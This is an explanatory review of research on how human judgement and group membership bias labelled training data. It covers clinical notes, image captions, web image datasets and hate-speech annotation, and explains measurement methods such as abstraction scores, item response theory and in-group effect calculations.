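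In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes by 12,027 clinicians in one American health system for language that cast doubt on patients. They trained a language model to recognise when words such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" (someone who gives an unreliable account of their own illness) were used in this way. Only 0.82% of notes contained this language. The odds were 1.55 times as high in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, and 1.29 times as high after adjusting for age, insurance, diagnoses of addiction and severe mental illness, hospital department and other factors. Notes about Black patients were also less likely to praise the patient as a good historian. Notes about Hispanic patients did not differ overall from those about White patients, while notes about Asian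 patients contained less doubt and more praise.

Clinicians were, however, less likely to describe Black patients than other patients as seeking drugs or narcotics. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians recognise this stereotype and avoid the phrase, but are not wary of "insists" and "claims". If so, a team that searches its text only for well-known slurs and stereotypes will miss the language that writers do not think to avoid. The researchers had no data on the clinicians' race, so they could not test whether any of these differences reflected in-group bias.

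Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, found a larger difference using a different list of words, which included "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refuse". They studied 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre. The odds of having a negative descriptor were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). If 5% of White patients had one, about 12% of otherwise similar Black patients would.

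Clinicians also copy one another's text. Sun and colleagues cite research in which staff typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes and imported most of the rest from earlier documents. Five notes that call a patient noncompliant may therefore repeat one clinician's judgement, which a model trained on them would count five times. Such language can also affect treatment. In an experiment by Anna Goddu and colleagues, clinicians who read a note about a hypothetical patient that used stigmatising language thought worse of the patient and planned less aggressive pain treatment than those who read a neutral version.

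These studies cannot show how much of the difference is bias. A patient may really have refused a treatment, and Sun and colleagues point out that a "noncompliant" patient may be unable to afford the drugs or may distrust the hospital. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, tried to separate some of the possible causes with records from the same hospital. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain, which doctors often treat with opioids, and 99% of the patients who had it were Black. Negative descriptors appeared in:

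- 15% of notes about patients with sickle cell disease
- 14% of notes about other patients with opioid use disorder
- 7% of notes about other Black patients
- 7% of notes about other patients with chronic pain
- 3% of notes about patients who were not Black and had none of these conditions

Wesevich and colleagues suggest that bias against sickle cell patients may have more to do with opioids than with race or chronic pain. But they had to leave race out of their main models because almost every patient with the disease was Black. A diagnosis of opioid use disorder is also a clinician's judgement. If clinicians give that diagnosis too readily to Black patients, adjusting for it will hide part of the racial bias.

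### Word choice and group membership

A description can favour one group even if every word is accurate. Suppose two new employees each miss a deadline. Their manager writes that the one from her own university "missed a deadline" and that the other "is unreliable". The first description covers one event, and the second suggests that it will happen again.

Maass (1989), in *Language use in intergroup contexts*, tested for linguistic intergroup bias in three experiments. People used more abstract language for their own group's good behaviour and the other group's bad behaviour than for their own group's bad behaviour and the other group's good behaviour. Abstract language makes an act sound like a trait, so this habit helps preserve a good opinion of the in-group and a bad opinion of the out-group. *Evidence of Linguistic Intergroup Bias in U.S. Print News Coverage of Immigration*, a 2017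 study, found the same pattern in newspapers, which language models commonly learn from.

Collins and Boyd (2025), in *Automating the Detection of Linguistic Intergroup Bias Through Computerized Language Analysis*, describe how researchers measure it. They count five kinds of words and give each a weight:

| Kind of word | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | hits | 1 |
| Interpretive action verb | hurts | 2 |
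| State verb | hates | 3 |
| Adjective | aggressive | 4 |
| Noun | bully | 5 |

The abstraction score is the average weight. A passage with two descriptive verbs and one adjective scores (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. The bias index is the abstraction score for desirable behaviour minus the score for undesirable behaviour. If a manager's notes on graduates of her own university score 3.5 for their successes and 2.0 for their failures, the index is +1.5. If her notes on other graduates score 2.2 and 3.4, the index is −1.2.

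In Maass's later paper, *Linguistic intergroup bias* (1995), northern and southern Italians used more abstract language for any behaviour that fitted a group's stereotype, good or bad. This suggests that the bias comes from expectation rather than loyalty to one's own group. But in another pair of experiments, with hunters, environmentalists and Italians from both regions, Maass found a stronger bias when something had threatened the writer's own group, which suggests that loyalty matters too. Collins and Boyd conclude that nobody can tell the two causes apart from the language alone.

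Maass (1996), in *Implicit Versus Explicit Strategies of Out-Group Discrimination*, found that people can restrain open favouritism fairly easily when they divide rewards, but have much more trouble controlling how abstractly they write. If a company tells its managers to be fair, their scores might therefore become fairer while the comments beside them remain biased.

Software can now count the types of words in a text. Collins and Boyd had people describe a fictional person in their own words, and automated scores for the 76 resulting texts came close to those of trained human coders. But these were short texts written for an experiment. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, a 2025 review, argues that counting types of words ignores the context that gives the words their meaning.

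The evidence from everyday writing is weaker. Govindarajan, Mahowald and colleagues studied tweets in which members of the US Congress mentioned one another, counting members of the same party as the in-group, in *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias* (2023). Tweets about the in-group were slightly warmer (a correlation of 0.2), but group membership had almost no relation to how specific a tweet was (−0.07). Specificity describes a whole sentence and is not quite the same as Maass's abstraction, so the finding does not refute her result. It does give a data team little reason to rely on vague language as a sign of bias.

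In a larger study, *Do they mean 'us'?*, Govindarajan, Zang and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern. They matched 6 million comments that American football fans posted during games to the team's chance of winning at that moment, and used a language model to mark every reference to either team in 100,000 of the comments. Fans referred to their own team less often as its chances improved, and the decline was almost linear. They mentioned opponents less often than their own team, and how often they did so did not vary with their team's chances. A search for hostile words would not detect any of this. The tagging is also hard for people, since three trained students scored only about 0.65 out of 1 for agreement with an expert.

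### Captions that go beyond the picture

Some of the judgements annotators add are easier to see in image captions, because a reader can compare the words with the picture. Flickr30K is a widely used collection of about 30,000 photographs, each with five captions by paid annotators. The annotators saw only the photograph, so if a caption mentions a person's job, motives or relationships and the photograph does not show them, the annotator assumed them.

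Emiel van Miltenburg's *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016) examines the assumptions annotators make when they describe photographs, and their habit of naming only some people's ethnicity. If a photograph shows a man with folded arms and a young woman looking at each other, an annotator who writes that he is her boss and is scolding her has assumed both his job and his motive. If annotators mention ethnicity when a baby is Black or Asian but not when it is White, each caption may be accurate, yet a model trained on them can learn that "baby" means a White baby unless the text specifies otherwise.

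Having several captions for each photograph helps a team find assumptions that annotators add to what is visible. If one annotator out of five calls a man a boss and the other four don't, the team can see that the photograph could be described without that assumption. If all five annotators share a habit, such as leaving White people's ethnicity unmentioned, the team can find it only by comparing captions across photographs of people from different groups.

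### Categories and images from the web

Bias can also enter through the categories and features that a team chooses. If the résumé company's engineers use "years without a career break" as a feature, they introduce a proxy for sex, even if no recruiter thought about career breaks. Filters can also introduce bias. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) describes lists of forbidden words that engineers used to remove offensive text from training data. The lists disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including LGBTQI+ communities' discussions of sexual health.

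Datasets from the web reflect what millions of people chose to photograph, write and publish. LAION-400M contains 400 million images with their accompanying online text, and developers have used it to train models that link pictures with words. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find almost 200 million people in these images and label their apparent sex and ethnicity. The software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as White, four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half had no clear ethnicity label.

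The researchers then selected images whose text contained any of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset. The share of men was 57% higher in the selected images, and the share of Black people was 51% higher. The share of people who appeared Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times their share of the whole dataset. The share of White people was 22% lower. These figures describe which people and words appear together on the web, but they do not show whether the cause is crime itself, the choices of news editors, or the words that people attach to photographs.

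Girrbach and colleagues also measured how much these patterns carry over into models. For each of 2,261 categories of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among the images whose text used the word. They compared this share with how strongly CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, associated the word with women rather than men. On three sets of test images, the share of women explained 57%, 64% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the figure was about 64%.

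This is strong evidence that models learn gender associations from their data. The percentage describes how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women. The researchers did not retrain a model on altered data, so the result does not show that cleaning the data would remove two thirds of the bias. They suggest that indirect associations and the training process may explain some of the rest. Birhane likewise warns against treating data as the only source of bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few images linked the categories with people who were not White.

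The audit also had to add new judgements about people. Its labels record how a classifier categorised someone's appearance, not how that person identifies. When two people checked a sample of the ethnicity labels, their agreement with each other (0.654) was only slightly higher than their agreement with the software (0.638), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

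### Telling the causes of a gap apart

When the company finds a point at which Group B receives lower scores, any of four causes could explain the gap. The company can narrow them down by assigning names at random to equivalent applications, as Kline and colleagues did, or by having reviewers score real applications with the names hidden.

| Cause | Example | Gap when names are random? | Gap when names are hidden? |
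|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | A recruiter scores the same project lower without meaning to | Yes | No |
| Open prejudice | A recruiter believes that Group B is less able and scores accordingly | Yes | No |
| Poor proxy | A recruiter rewards unpaid internships, which fewer people in Group B can afford and which do not predict good work | No | Yes |
| Real difference | Fewer Group B applicants know the necessary programming language | No | Yes |

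When names are assigned to applications at random, nothing else differs systematically between the groups, so any gap in how reviewers judge them must come from the reaction to the name. Hiding names prevents that reaction, but it works only if the rest of the application does not reveal the applicant's group. For example, a reviewer who reads that an applicant played on a women's rugby team can infer her gender without seeing her first name.

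Neither experiment separates implicit bias from open prejudice. Kline and colleagues set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated" and accept that it may come from official hiring practices, implicit bias or stereotypes about productivity. American law does not always require the distinction, because a court can infer a discriminatory motive from the difference in treatment.

To tell a poor proxy from a real difference, the company needs evidence about who later did the job well. It has this evidence only for people it hired, so it cannot learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. The evidence is usually a supervisor's rating, which is also one person's judgement of another and so belongs on the list of points to examine.

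The company can also learn little about old labels from experiments on current staff. It could take a sample of its 20,000 applications, hide the names on a random half and have its recruiters score them all again. If the gap between the groups were 0.8 points with names and 0.5 without, the names would account for about 0.3 points of the gap among these recruiters. If the people who gave the original scores have left, the company can only guess whether names affected their scores in the same way.

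## Measuring how annotators' group membership affects labels

Scoring applications again with the names hidden shows whether names affect the scores, but not whether recruiters from Group A and Group B react differently to the same applicant. An annotator group effect is a difference in labels for the same items that is associated with the annotator's group, or with whether the annotator belongs to the group the item concerns.

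The best evidence comes from datasets of comments labeled for hate speech rather than from job applications, because some of these datasets record both who gave each label and which group the comment was about. In-group bias in hiring would mean giving higher scores to applicants from one's own group, and the nearest equivalent here is labeling comments as hateful more readily when they target one's own group.

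### The same items, labelled by both groups

Suppose annotators from both groups label the same comments, half of them aimed at Group A and half at Group B. Group A's annotators mark 30% of the comments as hateful, and Group B's mark 40%. Those averages are compatible with two quite different situations:

| Annotators | Comments aimed at Group A | Comments aimed at Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
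| Group A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Group B, if they are stricter about everything | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Group B, if they are stricter only about their own group | 30% | 50% | 40% |

To measure the in-group effect, a team compares the percentage of comments that Group A's and Group B's annotators label hateful. It takes the gap between the two percentages on comments aimed at Group B and subtracts the gap on comments aimed at Group A. If Group B's annotators are 10 percentage points stricter on both sets of comments, the result is 10 − 10 = 0. If they are 20 points stricter on comments aimed at their own group and no stricter on the others, the result is 20 − 0 = 20 percentage points. The result does not show who is right, because Group B's annotators may be labeling too many comments about themselves as hateful, or Group A's may be labeling too few.

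Both groups also have to label the same comments, because otherwise a difference may come from the comments each group happened to receive. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) found this problem in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the University of California, Berkeley's large collection of social media comments. Hindu annotators happened to receive many of the comments with slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters, and they tended to rate them as not hateful. A team could easily mistake this for leniency among Hindus.

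Random assignment produces little overlap when a group is small. About 9% of the annotators in that corpus are Black and 0.7% are Muslim (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*). If four annotators are drawn from this pool at random, the chance that at least one is Black is about 32%, and the chance that at least one is Muslim is about 3%. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by collecting six labels for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group the post was about and half from other people. The résumé company has only one score for each of its 20,000 applications, so to get any overlap it would have to ask recruiters from both groups to score a sample again.

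The sample needs to be fairly large. With 100 independent labels for each of the four combinations of annotator group and target group, the margin of error on a 20-point effect is about 18 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 1,350 labels per combination, or somewhat fewer if both groups label the same comments.

### Race and stated beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) used only 15 posts so that every annotator could rate all of them. The annotators were 641 Americans, 85% of them White and 13% Black, who rated how offensive and how racist each post was. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words that did not refer to any group. The annotators then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, including one based on the Modern Racism Scale,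 which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

Annotators who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). Annotators' own race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White annotators rated them 3.59, a standardised difference of 0.30. The two groups did not differ significantly in their racism ratings. These effect sizes imply that race accounts for about 1% of the variation in the offensiveness ratings, and racist beliefs account for about 26%.

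The study included no posts attacking White people, so its results fill only part of the table above. Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected White annotators to find them more offensive.

Their second study, which was closer to an ordinary labelling project, had 173 annotators and 571 posts. Two Black annotators, two White conservatives and two White liberals rated each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and race was not a significant predictor. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, whereas in the first study they had rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. A team that compared only average strictness could miss this, because differences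 in opposite directions partly cancel out.

Sap and colleagues also checked Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high for racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and Sap and colleagues call this part a pilot.

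### Separating the annotator from the comment

Few projects have every annotator label every item. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods common in educational testing, can compare people who answered different questions. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which about 10,000 annotators labelled 50,000 comments. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as how disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising it was.

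The model takes two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and predicts the odds that an annotator will choose the higher one:

log(odds of the higher answer) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*

- *θ* is how hateful the comment is.
- *δ* is how hateful a comment must be before people agree with this question. It is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect.
- *α* is the annotator's severity, meaning how much hatefulness this person requires before giving a higher answer.
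- *τ* is how hard it is to move up to this particular answer from the one below.

The name "severity" is confusing, because a severe annotator in this model finds less hate. Suppose *θ* is 1.2, *δ* is 0.5 and *τ* is 0.2. For an annotator with a severity of 0, the log odds of choosing the higher of the two answers are 0.5, so the odds are 1.65 to 1 and she chooses it 62% of the time. For an annotator with a severity of 0.5, the log odds are 0, and he chooses it half the time. Software estimates all these quantities together from the whole dataset, and it can place annotators on one scale as long as shared comments link them. In this corpus, the scale is based on 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*).

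A single severity value for each annotator describes only how strict they are in general. Differential rater functioning occurs when an annotator's severity changes depending on which group an item is about. Sachdeva and colleagues looked for it in three ways.

They first fitted the model separately to comments aimed at Black people and comments aimed at White people. This gave two severities for each of 4,276 annotators who had labelled both kinds. The median Black annotator's severity was 0.35 lower for comments aimed at Black people, so the odds that this annotator would choose the higher answer were 1.42 (*e*^0.35) times as high as for equally hateful comments aimed at White people. For the median White annotator, this ratio was 0.97.

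The figure for White annotators looks neutral partly because the model measures each annotator against the whole pool, which is about three quarters White. The figure would also be near 1 if most White annotators underestimated hate against Black people to the same degree.

Next, they kept one severity per annotator and added a correction for each target group. The results agreed fairly well with those of the first method, with a correlation of 0.77. For most annotators the correction was not significantly different from zero, which is unsurprising because the average annotator labelled only about 17 comments.

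Finally, they added a correction for every combination of annotator race and target race, using the same eight racial groups for both. In most groups, annotators were more likely to find hate in comments aimed at their own group. The effect was significant for White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. The evidence is strong for the White and Black groups (*p* = 0.0001 and 0.0007), but the *p*-values for the other two are about 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing eight groups. Latino annotators showed no significant effect, although there were many of them. The paper once describes Black and White annotators as "more lenient" towards comments aimed at their own group, but this contradicts the results and appears to be a mistake.

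### Intensity and prevalence

Giorgi and colleagues used a simpler method on the same corpus, with 135,556 labels from 8,472 annotators. They took only the final question, which asked whether a comment was hate speech and allowed the answers yes, no and maybe. For each comment, they paired every label from an annotator in a given group with every label from an annotator outside it, and counted which of the two was higher. They then calculated two measures:

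- Intensity = (higher − lower) / (higher + lower)
- Prevalence = (higher + lower) / all pairs

Suppose a team compares 1,000 pairs of labels. In 700 the labels agree, in 200 the in-group annotator's label is higher, and in 100 it is lower. Intensity measures how one-sided the disagreements are, on a scale from −1 to 1, and here it is (200 − 100) / 300, or 0.33. Prevalence is the share of pairs that disagree, from 0 to 1, which here is 300 / 1,000, or 0.30.

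A team should report both prevalence and intensity. If the labels agree in 990 pairs and the in-group label is higher in the other ten, intensity is at its maximum of 1, but prevalence is 0.01. Multiplying the two gives the net share of pairs in which the in-group label is higher, which is 10% in the previous example and 1% in this one.

Giorgi and colleagues found a significant difference on in-group comments for 16 of the 29 groups they could test. In-group annotators found more hate than other annotators did in ten of these groups and less in six. Most intensities were between −0.25 and 0.25. Differences involving transgender annotators and targets were one-sided and common, with a prevalence above 0.4. Differences were also considerable for seniors and Mormons, though only 60 annotators were Mormon.

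The researchers also compared every kind of annotator with every kind of target, and 900 of the 1,950 combinations (46%) showed a significant difference. Teenagers and young adults generally found less hate than other annotators, and middle-aged people and seniors found more. Religious annotators tended to find more hate, and atheists tended to find less.

These results are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. The significance threshold was lenient (*p* < 0.1, after correcting for the number of tests). Unlike the table above, the in-group measure does not subtract general strictness, so a positive result for an older or religious group could just mean that its members are strict about everything. Counting pairs also gives a few comments far more weight than others. A reference comment with 20 in-group and 180 out-group annotators produces 3,600 pairs, while a comment with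 one of each produces one. Sachdeva and colleagues used the same corpus, so their finding and this one do not independently confirm each other.

### Language models in place of annotators

A team that cannot find enough annotators from a particular group might ask a language model to label data as a member of that group would. Giorgi and colleagues tested this with Solar, an open model with about 11 billion parameters. For every label in the dataset, they gave Solar the original annotator's characteristics, such as race, religion, age and politics, and asked it to label the same comment as that person would.

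The personas made little difference to the labels. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations of annotator and target showed a significant difference, compared with 900 for humans. In 36 combinations, both the humans and the model showed a significant difference, but the intensities were uncorrelated (−0.11), so the model's difference was often in the opposite direction from that of the people it was imitating. The frequency of disagreements was moderately correlated between the model and humans (0.49). Three other small models gave similar results.

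Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels by 2,614 annotators from five tasks, including rating offensiveness and politeness. The model predicted an annotator's labels better when the input included that person's age, gender, race and education than when it included only the text. An arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved predictions much more. Neither kind of information helped noticeably for annotators who were not in the training data. The model had mainly used unusual combinations of characteristics to recognise individuals, and had learned little about how the groups label.

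Larger and newer models also differ from human annotators. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the Measuring Hate Speech questions without personas. The models ranked comments in nearly the same order as people (a correlation of 0.92), but they needed stronger evidence to label a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Their ratings also varied with the targeted group in a different way from people's ratings. Model labels therefore cannot replace those of missing Group B annotators, even if they match human labels well on average.

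### How much group membership explains

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, annotators in Group B may find more hate on average than those in Group A, even though a particular annotator in Group B finds less than most people in Group A.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing annotators' groups helps to predict their labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators into random groups of the same sizes. The real groups gave no significant improvement over the random ones.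 For women, for example, the macro F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect) was 62.2 with no groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups.

This test is demanding because group information can add little to a model that already accounts for each annotator's habits. The toxicity in the comments was also general rather than aimed at the groups in the model. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the content concerns the annotators' own groups.

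More recent analyses reach similar conclusions. Maurer and colleagues studied four datasets with a statistical model that accounts for each annotator's general strictness and each comment's general offensiveness. In two of them, including the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of characteristics did. Among conservatives in that corpus, older annotators gave lower hate ratings than younger ones, while among liberals, older annotators gave higher ratings. The model had no variable for whether an annotator belonged to the group a comment was aimed at, so these results do not contradict the in-group effect that Sachdeva and colleagues found. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributed most of the variation in labels to the content of the tweets and found no significant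 effect of the annotator's gender after controlling for that content.

People from the same background can also disagree widely. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten annotators with similar social and demographic characteristics label the same 3,000 Italian comments about immigration. One annotator marked 379 comments as racist and another marked 1,575. A statistical model sorted the annotators into clusters of six and four, and the clusters disagreed most about politically charged comments. If a team hired one annotator from each cluster and the two also differed in ethnicity, it could mistake a personal difference for a group effect. The team would need to label with more people from each ethnic group, because collecting more labels from the same two people would not help.

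Group membership can explain little of the variation in individual labels and still change a dataset a great deal. Suppose 60% of Group B's annotators and 40% of Group A's would call a particular comment hateful. With equal numbers from each group, membership explains only 4% of the variation in their labels. But if the comment's label is decided by a majority vote of five annotators, it has a 68% chance of being labeled hateful when all five come from Group B and a 32% chance when all five come from Group A.

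### Error or expertise

When in-group annotators give a different label from other annotators, they may be biased in favour of their group, or they may understand something the others miss. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore call the difference "sensitivity" rather than "bias", since there is no agreed true label for how hateful a comment is. They suggest training majority-group annotators to notice what minority annotators notice. Giorgi and colleagues use the word "bias", but accept that some of the extra hate in-group annotators find may be real.

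Suvarna and colleagues treat the in-group's labels as correct, so they count every disagreement as an error by the out-group. They call it "amplified harm" when the out-group is stricter and "missed harm" when it is more lenient. In their data, in-group and out-group annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

Suvarna and colleagues found that out-group annotators rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than in-group annotators did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic. For posts about Black people, this is the opposite of what Sachdeva and colleagues found. The two studies used different material, since the posts in *ModelCitizens* came from a collection of machine-generated text. They also asked different questions. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so out-group annotators had to guess how other people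 would feel, and they may have guessed high to be safe. A team should not assume that in-group annotators will always be stricter.

Whether the in-group has expertise depends partly on what the label is for. Muslim annotators have direct knowledge that others lack about whether Muslims would find a post insulting, but knowing a platform's rule against threats may matter more when judging whether a post breaks it. Knowledge clearly helps with dialect. In a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and others, annotators were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when told that it was probably in African American English. When information alone moves out-group annotators towards the in-group's labels, the two groups originally differed at least partly because the out-group lacked knowledge.

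Annotators of different races may also respond to different wording. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), another analysis of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, found that the features of a comment associated with higher hate ratings differed by annotators' race. This could equally come from a difference in knowledge or in attitudes. The study explicitly does not treat the pattern as a fixed property of racial groups.

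Members of a group also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs reclaimed by the communities they target, criticises comparisons between in-groups and out-groups for assuming that all people of colour experience hate in the same way. In *ModelCitizens*, agreement among annotators, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group the posts were about. A label from three in-group annotators can easily change if three other members of the group replace them. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which examines how people and software label emotions in African American English, also takes its reference labels from in-group annotators alone, although their average pairwise agreement was only 0.32.

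A recruiter who scores graduates of her own university higher may be favouring them, or she may know that one of its courses is unusually demanding. The company can sometimes check which is true by comparing the graduates she prefers with other hires whom the other recruiters scored the same as those graduates. If the graduates she prefers do no better in the job, her knowledge is not helping. Most labels of offensiveness cannot be checked in an equivalent way.

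### Whether the effect is implicit

None of these studies shows that annotators were influenced without intending it. The strongest predictor Sap and colleagues found was the beliefs that annotators stated on a questionnaire, so it reflects explicit bias. Some of the correlation may arise because the questionnaire and the labelling task cover similar things. For example, one of the five anti-Black posts claimed that anti-Black racism is not a big deal. An annotator who agrees with that on a questionnaire will naturally not call the post racist.

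The effects of annotators' race and other characteristics on their labels don't show whether implicit bias is the cause. An annotator might apply a stricter standard to attacks on her own group knowingly, because she thinks they do more harm, or without noticing, and her labels would be the same in both cases.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a design that could help to distinguish the effects of identity that annotators notice from those they don't. Annotators label 30 short posts about immigration, religion, gender and sexuality, explain each label in at least 50 words, and rate from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt to the post. A control group gives personal details only after labelling, so that questions about identity cannot influence the labels. The design deliberately uses posts that people are likely to label differently depending on their background,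 so any effect will probably be larger than in an ordinary dataset. If annotators from two groups consistently gave different labels to posts for which they rated their identity as irrelevant, that would be evidence of an influence they had not noticed.

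## Organising labelling so that less bias gets in

Annotators' groups and beliefs affect their labels, and so does the way a team organises the work. If the résumé company pays people to score a new set of applications, it has to decide whom to hire, what to ask them, what to show them and how to combine their answers.

### Deciding whether the task has a right answer

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, the team writes guidelines, and annotators follow them whatever they personally think. In descriptive labelling, the team asks annotators for their own views and treats the dataset as a survey. The company's old scores fit neither description, because nobody told the recruiters what a score of 7 meant or set out to survey their tastes.

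Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions given to annotators affect their labels. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
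| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, using the formula (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). Two annotators in the opinion group agreed 73.9% of the time, but one answer was much more common than the other, so they would have agreed about 67.4% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.20. The short definition did not raise agreement, so a team that wants one standard has to write it out in detail.

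High agreement does not show that the standard is fair. If the guidelines tell recruiters to reward unpaid internships, every recruiter can follow them perfectly and still mark down applicants who could not afford to work for nothing. Because the guidelines are written down, other people can read this rule and object to it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each item. The company could then see how many of Group B's lost points come from the internship rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that no guidelines cover every case, and that implicit biases may persist even under explicit guidance.

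Descriptive labelling makes it hard to tell whether two annotators disagree because they hold different opinions or because one made a careless mistake. Showing each annotator some items twice helps, because annotators should be more likely to repeat an opinion than a mistake.

The case for a single standard is strongest where people have a claim to equal treatment. Two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same score whichever recruiter reads their applications, and if a platform removes someone's post, that person should be able to look up the rule.

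Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers about annotation in *The Consensus Trap* and argue for keeping annotators' disagreements. They argue that teams manufacture "ground truth", the labels treated as correct, by choosing annotators and merging their answers. If a question has no universal answer, merging replaces the minority's judgement with the majority's. Agreement measures such as kappa make this worse, because a team can raise its score by removing annotators who dissent.

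The review sorts papers by theme and does not estimate how often this happens, so it is a better guide to how the harm arises than to its size. Some disagreement is also not worth keeping. If one recruiter favours graduates of her own university and another does not, the company has no reason to preserve both views. The value of keeping a disagreement depends on whether people hold different legitimate views or some of them are wrong, and a team may not know which in advance.

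Munir and colleagues describe projects in which annotators explain their labels to one another and discuss the cases they disagree on. They report that disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and that only discussion among local experts can resolve it. A team should save the labels people gave before the discussion, because a senior annotator may persuade the others even when wrong.

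### Deciding what annotators may see

Hiding names and photographs works only if nothing else in the application reveals the person's group. To check this, the company can hide them in a sample of applications and ask a few reviewers to guess each applicant's group. If the reviewers do much better than chance, the applications still contain proxies for group.

Hiding information from annotators can also create bias if they need it to understand what they are reading. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and one of about 100,000 sorted into hateful, abusive, spam and none of these. The researchers used software to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American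 English. The higher this probability, the more likely annotators were to have called the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

These correlations could partly reflect how the tweets were collected, since the first collection came from searching Twitter for terms in a database of hate speech. But models trained on the labels made more mistakes on tweets in African American English. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the model trained on the first collection wrongly marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with White speakers. For the "abusive" label in the second collection, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. These rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, so they leave out any harmless tweets that the annotators had marked as offensive.

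The first model's overall accuracy, however, was higher for tweets in African American English (94.3%) than for the others (87.5%). At most about an eighth of the African American English tweets lacked the "offensive" label, so a model that overused the label was still usually right about them. A team that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the model worked better for speakers of the dialect.

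The bias also appeared in tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, where the first model was 1.5 times as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if its author was Black. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports systematic racial bias in models trained on each of five collections of tweets.

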